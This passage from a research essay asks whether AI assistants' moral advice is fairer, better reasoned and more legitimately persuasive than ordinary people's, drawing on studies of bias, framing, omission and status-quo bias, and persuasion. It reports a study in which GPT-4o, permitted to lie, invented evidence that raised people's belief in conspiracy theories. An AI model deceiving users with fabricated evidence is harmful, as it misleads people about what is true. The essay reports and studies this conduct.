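The shift affected men as well as women, and White people as well as Black people, so it is poor evidence of hostility to minorities in particular. It looks more like the models give people extra consideration when their identity is labeled but not when it is hidden. Working through a puzzle may also change how a model decides, and the three main conditions did not include a puzzle about something irrelevant to test for this. The shift was modest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three models, including GPT-4o, became kinder when they had to work out the identity.

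A few models make large moral distinctions between groups even when the prompt states the group explicitly. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.0 for abusing a woman and 6.1 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.5 for abusing a woman and rated abusing a man 7 every time, although it rated torturing either one 7. Two models rated everything unacceptable, and one, DeepSeek V4-Flash, rated everything acceptable.

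People also tend to protect women from harm more than men, as Bolzoni and Capraro note, so some of this may be a human bias that models have learned. No people answered the same question, so nobody knows whether the models' gap is wider than the public's. The question is also far from ordinary life, and the models could reply only with a number, so they couldn't give their reasons. But smaller changes matter too. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that six families of models judged the fairness of the same act differently when only the gender or pronoun changed.

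A user could easily absorb such a leaning without reading any prejudiced statement. Suppose a landlord asks whether he ought to give a tenant another month to pay, and quotes her message. If the assistant trusts her a little less because of her dialect, he gets advice about one tenant, with sensible reasons. He wouldn't see it as a view about Black people, and his survey answers would stay the same. But he would treat her worse, and if this happened with several tenants, he might come to think of tenants like her as unreliable.

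People do follow biased recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people choosing job candidates followed the recommendations of a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, while people without the AI chose equally across groups. The unaided people were fairer than the AI, the opposite of what the field experiments found. Participants in a study may detect that they are being tested for prejudice, as the models did when they saw identical applications, while employers sorting real applications don't. The experiment measured choices made with the AI's recommendation at hand, so it cannot show whether anyone's views changed afterwards.

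Not everyone receives the same default. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small models with requests about sensitive topics such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. They almost never refused requests phrased in African American English or Singlish, but their answers to these were less sanitised and sometimes more negative. If larger assistants behave the same way, people who ask the same question in different kinds of English may drift toward somewhat different views.

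Moving toward the defaults would probably make the average person less prejudiced in what they say about groups, at least if they still hold some open prejudice. It is less clear whether it would improve how they treat someone whose group is only implied. Current models seem about fair when a name implies the group and probably less than fair when dialect does, and no one has compared them with the public on moral questions.

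### A test of the comparative claim

A good test would put the same cases to people and to assistants. Researchers could write several hundred everyday dilemmas like the landlord's, each in three versions. The tenant would write in standard English in the first, African American English in the second, and standard English with slang and typing errors in the third. The third version would separate a reaction to the dialect from a reaction to careless writing. Other sets could vary names, ages or a mention of a disability. Each person and each new conversation with an assistant should get only one version of a case, because both people and models behave better when it is obvious that they are being tested. Specialists in housing or family disputes could rate how much weight any of these details deserves, so that a reasonable allowance for a disability would not count as bias.

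Comparing a random sample of the public with the leading assistants in their ordinary form, by how much their advice differs between versions, would show which is less prejudiced, but not whether users improve. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest testing whether people take on a model's biases, against a baseline of people who have no help. Researchers could extend this by randomly assigning people to use an assistant, talk with a friend or have no adviser for several months, and then giving everyone new cases to judge alone. At the end, they would need to ask participants for their views of the groups and their advice to the tenant. If only the stated views improve, the assistant will not have changed how people treat others. The claim that convergence makes people less prejudiced also requires the gap between versions to shrink, and by more than it does for those who talked to a friend.

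## Whether the defaults are better reasoned than people's own judgments

An adviser can treat every group alike and still reason badly, for example by overlooking something important or changing its verdict when somebody rephrases the question. The case for convergence therefore also depends on assistants making such mistakes less often than the average person.

### Knowing what matters in a case

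Chiu and colleagues (2025) built MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria, such as whether an analysis identifies everyone the decision affects. One model writes an analysis, and a second marks whether it meets each criterion. Leading models scored only about 60 to 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this underrated the models. The philosophers had listed every point they considered relevant, while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves some relevant points out. So Zhu and Lazar had models write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, and measured how much of the philosophers' schemes the models' schemes covered.

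| Model | Philosophers' criteria its marking scheme covered | Score of its essay on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

The models' schemes also contained points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar picked the 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, and even there the models had 2.26 times as many unmatched points as the philosophers. Much of the difference was advice about reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions or connecting an argument to its conclusion. The two sides had about equal numbers of unmatched points on consequences and on the duties that come with a role.

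The bottom rows of the table are a reason for caution because Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, produced schemes that covered nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A test that barely separates these two models probably measures exposure to the usual moral considerations in training text more than the ability to reason with them.

The same problem affects Zhu and Lazar's other main result. The philosophers' instructions told them to write general criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria were too specific and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The average essay score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, another very small model, scored 89.0, almost as high as GPT-5.4's 89.9. The old criteria may have been needlessly fussy, but the rewriting may also have removed whatever distinguished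 a very good analysis from a passable one. Because models did both the rewriting and the reviewing, philosophers who have not seen the scores could check both possibilities.

Nobody gave either task to ordinary people. Zhu and Lazar admit that without human essays for comparison, they can't tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person would get. Still, few people asked about a quarrel at work would produce 85% of a philosopher's list, so a leading assistant can probably list more of the relevant considerations than the average person would think of unaided.

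But users see the essays, which left out about three in ten of the points. Someone who asks an assistant what she should consider may therefore learn more than someone who asks what to do. Her account of the quarrel will also be messier than a benchmark dilemma, which states the relevant facts. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

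### Why a better rating is not better advice

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's advice with that of The New York Times's ethics columnist. According to the psychologist Maximilian Maier, quoted in Dolan's (2025) *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, people rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Maier thinks these higher ratings don't make the advice sounder.

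Post-training affects the length and layout of a model's answers and its readiness to agree, and raters may judge its moral advice more favorably because of these traits. A newspaper columnist, by contrast, has limited space and sometimes tells letter writers that they are in the wrong. Readers are also influenced by who they think wrote the advice. *A moral Turing test* examined how people's agreement with a moral judgment depends on whether they believe a person or a machine wrote it.

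Even if everyone wrote in the same style, ratings would be poor evidence that convergence improves on the average person's moral judgment. Raters can judge moral advice only by their own moral sense, so advice that corrects a mistake they share will look wrong to them. In 1800, most raters would have approved of an assistant that told a wife her wages belonged to her husband.

Raters also usually see one reply to one question, so an assistant that argued persuasively for opposite conclusions on two days might earn high marks for both replies.

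### One dilemma, two wordings

Researchers can look for this kind of inconsistency without knowing the right answer by asking a question in two ways that should lead to the same decision. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help.

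*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to moral questions even when rewording reversed what "no" meant, which led them to contradict themselves. On everyday dilemmas from Reddit, people's answers showed a gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the four models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7. Suppose a model with the largest gap was asked whether someone should go and help a roommate or stay where he is, and was otherwise equally likely to recommend either choice. It would recommend helping about 33% of the time if asked "Should he go?" and 67% of the time if asked "Should he stay?"

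Cheung and colleagues were also studying omission bias, which means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. They needed several wordings to separate it from a bias toward answering "no", as the roommate example shows. In the first question, answering "no" means doing nothing, so both biases favour staying on the call. In the second, the bias toward "no" favours going to help, while omission bias favours staying.

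In the first of three experiments, researchers gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative American sample. In the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to legalise medically assisted suicide or expose wrongdoing, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The result held up in a second experiment with 474 people and a third, using dilemmas from Reddit, with 491.

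The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did, but much of this extra altruism seems to come from the same reluctance to recommend a change, which makes it less impressive. According to 404 Media, people chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping meant doing something new. The models also chose to help about half the time when helping required action, but they did so 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on, as with staying in a job you hate that helps many people.

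A defender could reply that omission bias is not always a mistake. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save him, and a surgeon who refuses to kill one patient for organs that would save five is not making an error. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that some biases serve people well, so deciding which ones to remove from a model is an ethical choice. However, Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction even when acting would break no moral rule, which a principle against doing harm would not explain. And no moral theory recommends answering "no" to both questions about the roommate.

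Cheung and colleagues think the biases probably come from post-training. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version without fine-tuning showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both strongly. Maier says the biases were induced by training toward what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. If that is right, people's approval helped cause the biases, which is another reason not to treat high ratings as a sign of good reasoning.

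The two biases would affect users differently. A bias toward "no" would push people in different directions depending on how they worded their questions, so it would scatter their views more than draw them together. Omission bias would push everyone toward inaction. In practice, both may often favour the same answer, because people considering a change usually ask whether to make it. The warehouse worker who found the fire exits locked would probably ask "Should I report this?", and both biases favour telling him no. He might get better advice by asking whether it is all right to keep quiet. Cheung and colleagues studied the advice and not its effect on people, so whether such answers would change what he did is unknown.

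An AI model can give different moral advice even when the question is worded identically. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two OpenAI models 1,000 times each about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and most of its other replies avoided an answer. The reasoning model o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini did in 40.1% of its replies. Reasoning may have made the answer about the lever more consistent, but a consistent answer can still be wrong, and these results don't show whether it would stay the same if the question were reworded.

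### Verdicts that depend on how the story is told

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested stability on a much larger scale. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways without changing the conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models then judged who, if anyone, was at fault.

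Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, because the models gave a different verdict on 4 to 13% of cases when given the same text again. Changing the point of view, but not what anyone had done, flipped 24.3%. One version kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other had an outside narrator tell the story about "the main person".

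The researchers also added single sentences meant to influence the verdict. The models blamed the narrator more when he reported that most people thought he had overreacted, or admitted that he had reacted this way before. Some of this is reasonable, since a pattern of behaviour is relevant to blame. When he insisted that he had done nothing wrong, the models often blamed him more, as a human listener might.

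The way the researchers set up the task had the largest effect. On a sample of 1,200 posts, they asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a separate message, or gave the model only the story, with no instructions. A model reached the same verdict under all three arrangements only 35.7% of the time. That figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers had to sort the free-form replies into five categories, and two human readers agreed on the category for only 66% of the replies they checked. The readers agreed on 89% when they had to decide only whether the reply blamed the narrator. But even under the arrangements that required a verdict in a fixed format, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. A company's choice of format, which users don't see, can therefore affect whether a model tells a user she was at fault.

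The flips in the model's verdicts were concentrated in ambiguous cases, especially those where it had blamed nobody. Supporters of convergence can fairly say that an unstable verdict does less harm where either answer is defensible, but people seldom ask for advice when the answer is obvious.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test human judges on the altered posts, so their results don't show that people are more consistent than the models. People's verdicts also depend on who tells the story, which is why trials let both sides speak. Cheung and colleagues' comparison is more useful because people answered the same reworded dilemmas as the models, and people answered more consistently.

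### Favouring what is already in place

In October 2026 Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo published *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a typical pair of questions. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot says no. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot says to keep it.

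The researchers wrote 24 policy scenarios on subjects such as animal welfare and equality. They gave each one to six chatbots with trade-offs of every whole percentage from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and collected 28,800 replies. The chatbots recommended the plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place and about 34% when it was new, so their answer must have depended on the framing in at least 36% of cases. Two newer models from 2026 followed the same pattern, but advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

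University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots suggested electric cars more often to users from Norway than to users from Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. If drivers followed this advice, they would slow a change the public was making on its own.

A preference for existing policy can be sensible, since somebody usually had a reason for adopting it, and undoing it costs money and can damage trust. Models may lean toward existing policies partly because they assume those policies have merits and are expensive or disruptive to change. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found no confirmed status quo or default effect in tests where the label was assigned at random and switching was free, though it does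 not claim to rule one out. Wynes thinks the lean could be good in areas such as proven medical advice.

This defence works less well for moral questions. Harmful institutions can also have reasons behind them and people who have adapted to them, as slavery did. The Waterloo results suggest that an assistant would not reliably raise the doubts that moral reform starts from. They don't show that chatbots are worse than their users, because people have status quo bias too.

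### Fair shares and selfless swaps

We might also hope that a machine with no interests of its own would be impartial. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fair Like Us?* by giving models and 150 people the same problems about dividing goods. In one, the respondent is one of four pirates sharing a treasure that he values at $236. He gets a trophy and a jacket that are together worth $73 to him, more than a quarter of the total, and has to say whether his share is acceptable.

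Economists distinguish several standards of fairness for such cases. A division is proportional if each of the four people gets at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. When items such as trophies can't be split, an envy-free division often doesn't exist, so economists also use looser standards that permit a little envy. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a looser standard. Most models accepted them far less often, and the most advanced models almost never did.

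Being stricter does not make the models fairer. Someone who insists on a perfect division when none is possible may block an arrangement that everyone could accept. An assistant that encouraged siblings to do this when dividing their mother's furniture would prolong the quarrel.

In another version, each participant could see what every share was worth to everyone and could swap with another pirate. When a swap would help at least one pirate and hurt neither, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. Someone who followed the models' example would miss fewer of these gains.

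People, however, were more willing than most models to make swaps that helped someone else at their own expense. Suppose I value my share at $73 and yours at $65, while you value yours at $40 and mine at $80. Swapping would cost me $8 and gain you $40, so I would do it if I counted our interests equally. A substantial fraction of people made such swaps, but most models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, never did. Three models also made purely selfish swaps significantly more often than people did.

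A model in this experiment may have been playing a pirate who likes treasure, which is different from advising someone to be selfish. But changing the pirates into siblings or refugees made little systematic difference to the fairness judgments, so the theme alone doesn't explain those. The swaps also fit surprisingly well with Cheung and colleagues' results, even though the models were altruistic there. In both experiments, the models seldom went further than people when helping someone meant actively making a sacrifice. It would be worth testing whether assistants ever ask more of their users than the users already ask of themselves, since in most moral traditions people should sometimes be told to do more.

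### More weight on care, less on loyalty

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In the United States, liberals tend to give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). He compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample in a 2015 study.

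The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people did. But on average they were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, such as a boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway, and more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The biggest difference was on loyalty, where one scene shows an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models' judgments differed more from the public's.

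Someone who thinks this is an improvement can point out that people have often defended cruelty by appealing to loyalty, authority and purity. Some defenders of American laws against interracial marriage, for example, spoke of keeping races pure. People who give such appeals less weight are harder to recruit for similar causes. The trend with capability might also mean that better reasoning leads in this direction. Kirgis had expected something like it, because reasoning makes a model more likely to weigh trade-offs instead of applying rules.

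But newer models have also had different post-training, so developers' choices could have caused the same trend. Kirgis says he cannot tell where the differences come from, and calls his results preliminary. He suggests that loyalty may score low because it often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. Ignorance of the duties that come with a role is an unlikely explanation, at least for current models, because models listed those duties about as often as philosophers did in Zhu and Lazar's comparison.

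This tilt seems to reflect different values rather than better reasoning. Someone who thinks the employee behaved badly gives loyalty more weight than the model's answers do, but he has not misunderstood the scene, got a fact wrong or contradicted himself. Giving less weight to loyalty to one's own group would still improve the views of the manager who favoured familiar names, though perhaps not those of the woman who supports her brother.

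The public's views may also have moved since 2015, and the gap would probably be wider in countries where more people put family and religious authority first. These profiles also depend on how the questions are asked. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. When they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2's apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed, because it nearly always picked (B) when it answered. Llama 2 is an old model, and Kirgis avoided this problem by asking for ratings, but he used only one wording for each scene.

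### Which results hold for newer models

The evidence varies a good deal in age:

| Finding | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Models know most of the considerations philosophers list | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 |
| Models take mutually beneficial swaps but rarely selfless ones | GPT-5.6-Terra, 2026 |
| Models favour existing policies over new ones | Two models from 2026 |
| Verdicts change with the point of view | GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 |
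| Models weigh care and fairness more, and loyalty less, than people | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others, 2025 |
| Models show stronger omission bias than people, and a "no" bias | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, 2024 |

The strongest finding against the defaults is that people answered reworded dilemmas more consistently than models did, but it is also the oldest. Companies may have fixed the "no" bias since then without mentioning it. This would be easy, because a developer can generate thousands of reworded pairs and train a model to answer them consistently. The status quo results suggest that the broader reluctance to recommend change has lasted longer. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which covered 52 models, also found that updates did not reliably bring a model's choices closer to human ones.

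### What would settle the matter

Zhu and Lazar recommend giving people and models the same moral analysis task, which would supply the missing human comparison. The cases should be accounts that real people wrote, with irrelevant details left in so that participants have to work out what matters. A random sample of the public, a group of philosophers and the leading assistants in their ordinary form would each write advice. Editors could then rewrite every answer in the same plain style and at a similar length, so that style could not explain any advantage the assistants had over the public. Philosophers who didn't know the source of each answer could mark it for overlooked considerations, factual mistakes and conclusions that don't follow.

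A second test would measure consistency. Researchers would write several versions of each case that ought to get the same verdict, with the question reversed, the narrator changed, or the existing arrangement swapped with the new one. Where an existing arrangement has real advantages, both versions would have to state them. The researchers would return to the same people after some weeks, when they had forgotten their first answers, and compare how often people and assistants contradicted themselves. This test requires no agreement about which verdicts are right. However, an assistant could be consistently wrong, so the test can show that a default is badly reasoned but not that it is well reasoned.

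Testing the argument about loyalty needs a different study design. Researchers could run a deliberative poll without AI, recording people's judgments on a set of cases before and after briefing and discussion. If those judgments moved toward the answers AI assistants had given to the same cases at the start, that would be good evidence that the defaults match the views people reach through careful thought. If participants remained just as attached to loyalty, the low weight that models give it would look like a result of their makers' preferences or their training text. If participants remained divided, the poll could not show that either side had reasoned better.

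## Whether people change their minds for reasons or because the AI said so

Someone who copies a well-reasoned default gets a better verdict, but she gets better grounds for it only if she also takes in the reasoning. Influence is earned when a person changes her view because of reasons she has weighed and accepts. Other influence comes from things like an AI's confident tone or the bare fact that it recommended one side. The difference matters to anyone who thinks people should see moral reasons for themselves or who worries that a default may be wrong. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of influence from a survey score, so they have to look for indirect evidence.

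### What changes minds about conspiracy theories

The most encouraging experiments deal with facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then replied over three rounds with evidence against those particular reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded significantly two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that weren't discussed also weakened. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello sees "cause for optimism" about people's willingness to change their minds when they hear good arguments.

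The finding looks sound, although the journal Science, which published the study, attached an expression of concern to it in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, covering 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

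Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones change people's minds. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose belief in their chosen theory averaged 82 out of 100 at the start.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
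| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI has instructions to be as brief as it can | 13.8 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or arguments did clearly worse. In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. A full conversation lowered it by 14.6 points, and a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4. So most of the effect does not depend on rapport or on wearing people down.

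The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality might each have had a small effect that it missed. The model that had to do without facts turned to stories and feelings instead, and 91% of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected by the events. Evidence apparently persuades much better than sympathy does, but nobody tested a denial with nothing else added.

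Across three experiments with 2,594 people, belief fell by about two more points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but it still fell by about 11 points among people with low trust. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people and found that belief fell by a similar amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

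### Evidence that people cannot check

Blind faith in machines is therefore not the main cause, but people may still be trusting the AI's facts. In one conversation the model cited a US government institute for the claim that some steel had reached 1,000°C. A believer can judge whether that figure answers his doubt, but he has to take the figure itself on trust, so weighing the argument carefully won't protect him if the figure is false. Replies that cited experts and sources were associated with larger falls in belief, though the association was weaker than for replies that rebutted the person's own reasons.

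Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. One participant initially rated their belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49 out of 100. The rating rose to 99 after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10 after a second conversation that corrected that evidence. On average, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

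These people heard reasons and accepted them, so they were not deferring as users of Howell's imagined app would, and their changes of mind were earned under the definition as written. But about 23% of the checkable claims on the conspiracy side were false, compared with 4.5% on the other side. It seems better to say that influence is fully earned only if the reasons are also honest, so whether it is earned depends on the model as well as the listener.

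When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, the rise in belief from arguing for a conspiracy theory shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall from arguing against one stayed at about 11. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory. Listeners were also slightly easier to persuade of the truth. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, and 7% when it argued for it. Most of the truth's advantage, though, came from the instruction to be accurate.

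### From false beliefs to prejudice

Some prejudice rests on false beliefs of the same sort, and evidence may help to correct it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested AI conversations on 1,224 people who believed such theories. Belief fell, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of the manager who wrongly assumed that applicants with foreign names would need extra help. It is a weaker guide to someone like Klincewicz's John, whose problem was that he didn't think Chinese people counted.

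People who understand why one claim is false should be better at judging the next one, but the evidence that talking to an AI has this effect is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that people who had talked to an AI about conspiracy theories concerning the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump were less receptive to such theories about the second attempt. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. Perhaps people apply a conclusion to a similar event more easily than they learn a method for judging claims.

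### Why lasting change looks earned

Psychologists distinguish compliance, in which someone goes along outwardly, from internalisation, in which she makes the view her own. A participant who lowers her rating to please the researchers has little reason to keep it low two months later. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, people respond either to the arguments themselves or to surface cues, such as the speaker's expertise, and changes based on arguments tend to last longer.

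Researchers who study AI persuasion rely on this reasoning. Costello and colleagues take the two-month result as a sign that the change reflected more than a brief wish to please. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, by Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues, treats persistence over two weeks as a sign that people had internalised a model's arguments.

But even if changes that rest on reasons tend to last, other changes may last too. Suppose that half of all changes of mind after AI advice are earned, and that 80% of the earned ones last two months, against 60% of the rest. Out of 100 changes, 40 earned and 30 unearned ones last, so learning that a change has lasted raises the probability that it was earned only from 50% to about 57%. Durability would be strong evidence if unearned changes nearly always faded, but there is no good reason to think they do. People can keep childhood prejudices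 all their lives. The manager never examined his preference for familiar names, yet it lasted for years because nobody around him challenged it.

Durability does count against one explanation, that people were only being polite to the researchers.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

In 2023 Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed that people moved toward ChatGPT's advice about the trolley problem, even though that advice was inconsistent. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* adds that participants in the 2023 study underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them. But few people have to decide whether to sacrifice a life, and the experiment could not show why participants followed the advice.

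Landes had already argued, with Voinea and Uszkai, that an assistant should point people to reasons and let them consider those reasons themselves. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people treat AI advice that way. It used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. Participants answered on a slider that ran from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

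In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice, and the label made no significant difference. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, so how much the advice moved them had little to do with what they thought of the adviser. Because nobody answered without advice, the study can't show whether the selfish advice, the altruistic advice or both changed people's answers.

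*A moral Turing test* seems to conflict with this, because its participants agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, whatever the true source. But they were guessing at the source, and people may guess that an AI wrote a judgment because they dislike it. Landes and colleagues chose the label themselves, so their study is a better test of a label's effect.

Study 2 tested whether a bad record would make an adviser less persuasive. Its 490 participants answered one dilemma and then questioned a chatbot called AdviceAI, which had been secretly instructed to be helpful or useless. The useless version advised someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three varieties of potted plant. Participants then saw advice on their original dilemma, supposedly from the same chatbot, and answered again. Their answers changed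 by 18.5 points on average, with no significant difference between those who had used the helpful version and those who had used the useless one. Selfish advice changed answers by 22.2 points and altruistic advice by 14.8.

These averages count movement in either direction, including any that had nothing to do with the advice. In the study's statistical model, the net movement was about 18 points toward the selfish option after selfish advice and 6 to 11 points toward the altruistic one after altruistic advice. There are two likely reasons for the difference. Most people already lean toward keeping the promise, which leaves less room to move that way, and some wanted the extra $100 and were glad to hear that taking it was reasonable.

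*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people usually move only 20% to 30% of the way toward other people's advice. Its own experiment found substantial changes in moral judgment after people read a language model's counterarguments, but it had no human adviser for comparison.

Study 2 shows that people don't need to respect an adviser's record to follow its advice. That would make sense if they were judging the reasons, since a poor source can still give good ones. Study 3 tested whether they were, using 663 people. Everyone first used the helpful AdviceAI and then received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read good reasons for it. Another read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the length similar. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient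 and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and good reasons were not significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people use a rule of thumb, "this advice seems good enough", in which they check a recommendation for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, give it weight because the AI made it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl similarly reported in 2026 that a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice about a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive.

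This is the best direct evidence that people take AI moral advice on authority, but reasons may also have mattered. The published averages imply that the group given good reasons moved about 10 points, compared with 7 for the group without them. Based on the reported statistics, a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly 800 people in each group, and Study 3 had about 220. Reasons could therefore account for a fair part of the movement without producing a detectable difference.

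The dilemmas may also have hidden the effect of reasons. Everyone can see that selling to the stranger brings in $100 and breaks a promise, so the advice had little to add. The restatement mentioned both offers, and some readers may have thought the choice through again. Evidence can tell a conspiracy believer something he had never heard, which might explain why it accounted for most of the persuasion in one set of experiments and very little in the other. If so, an assistant is more likely to change minds for good reasons on questions like capital punishment, where a person's view may depend on what he believes about deterrence, than on whether to let an uncle down.

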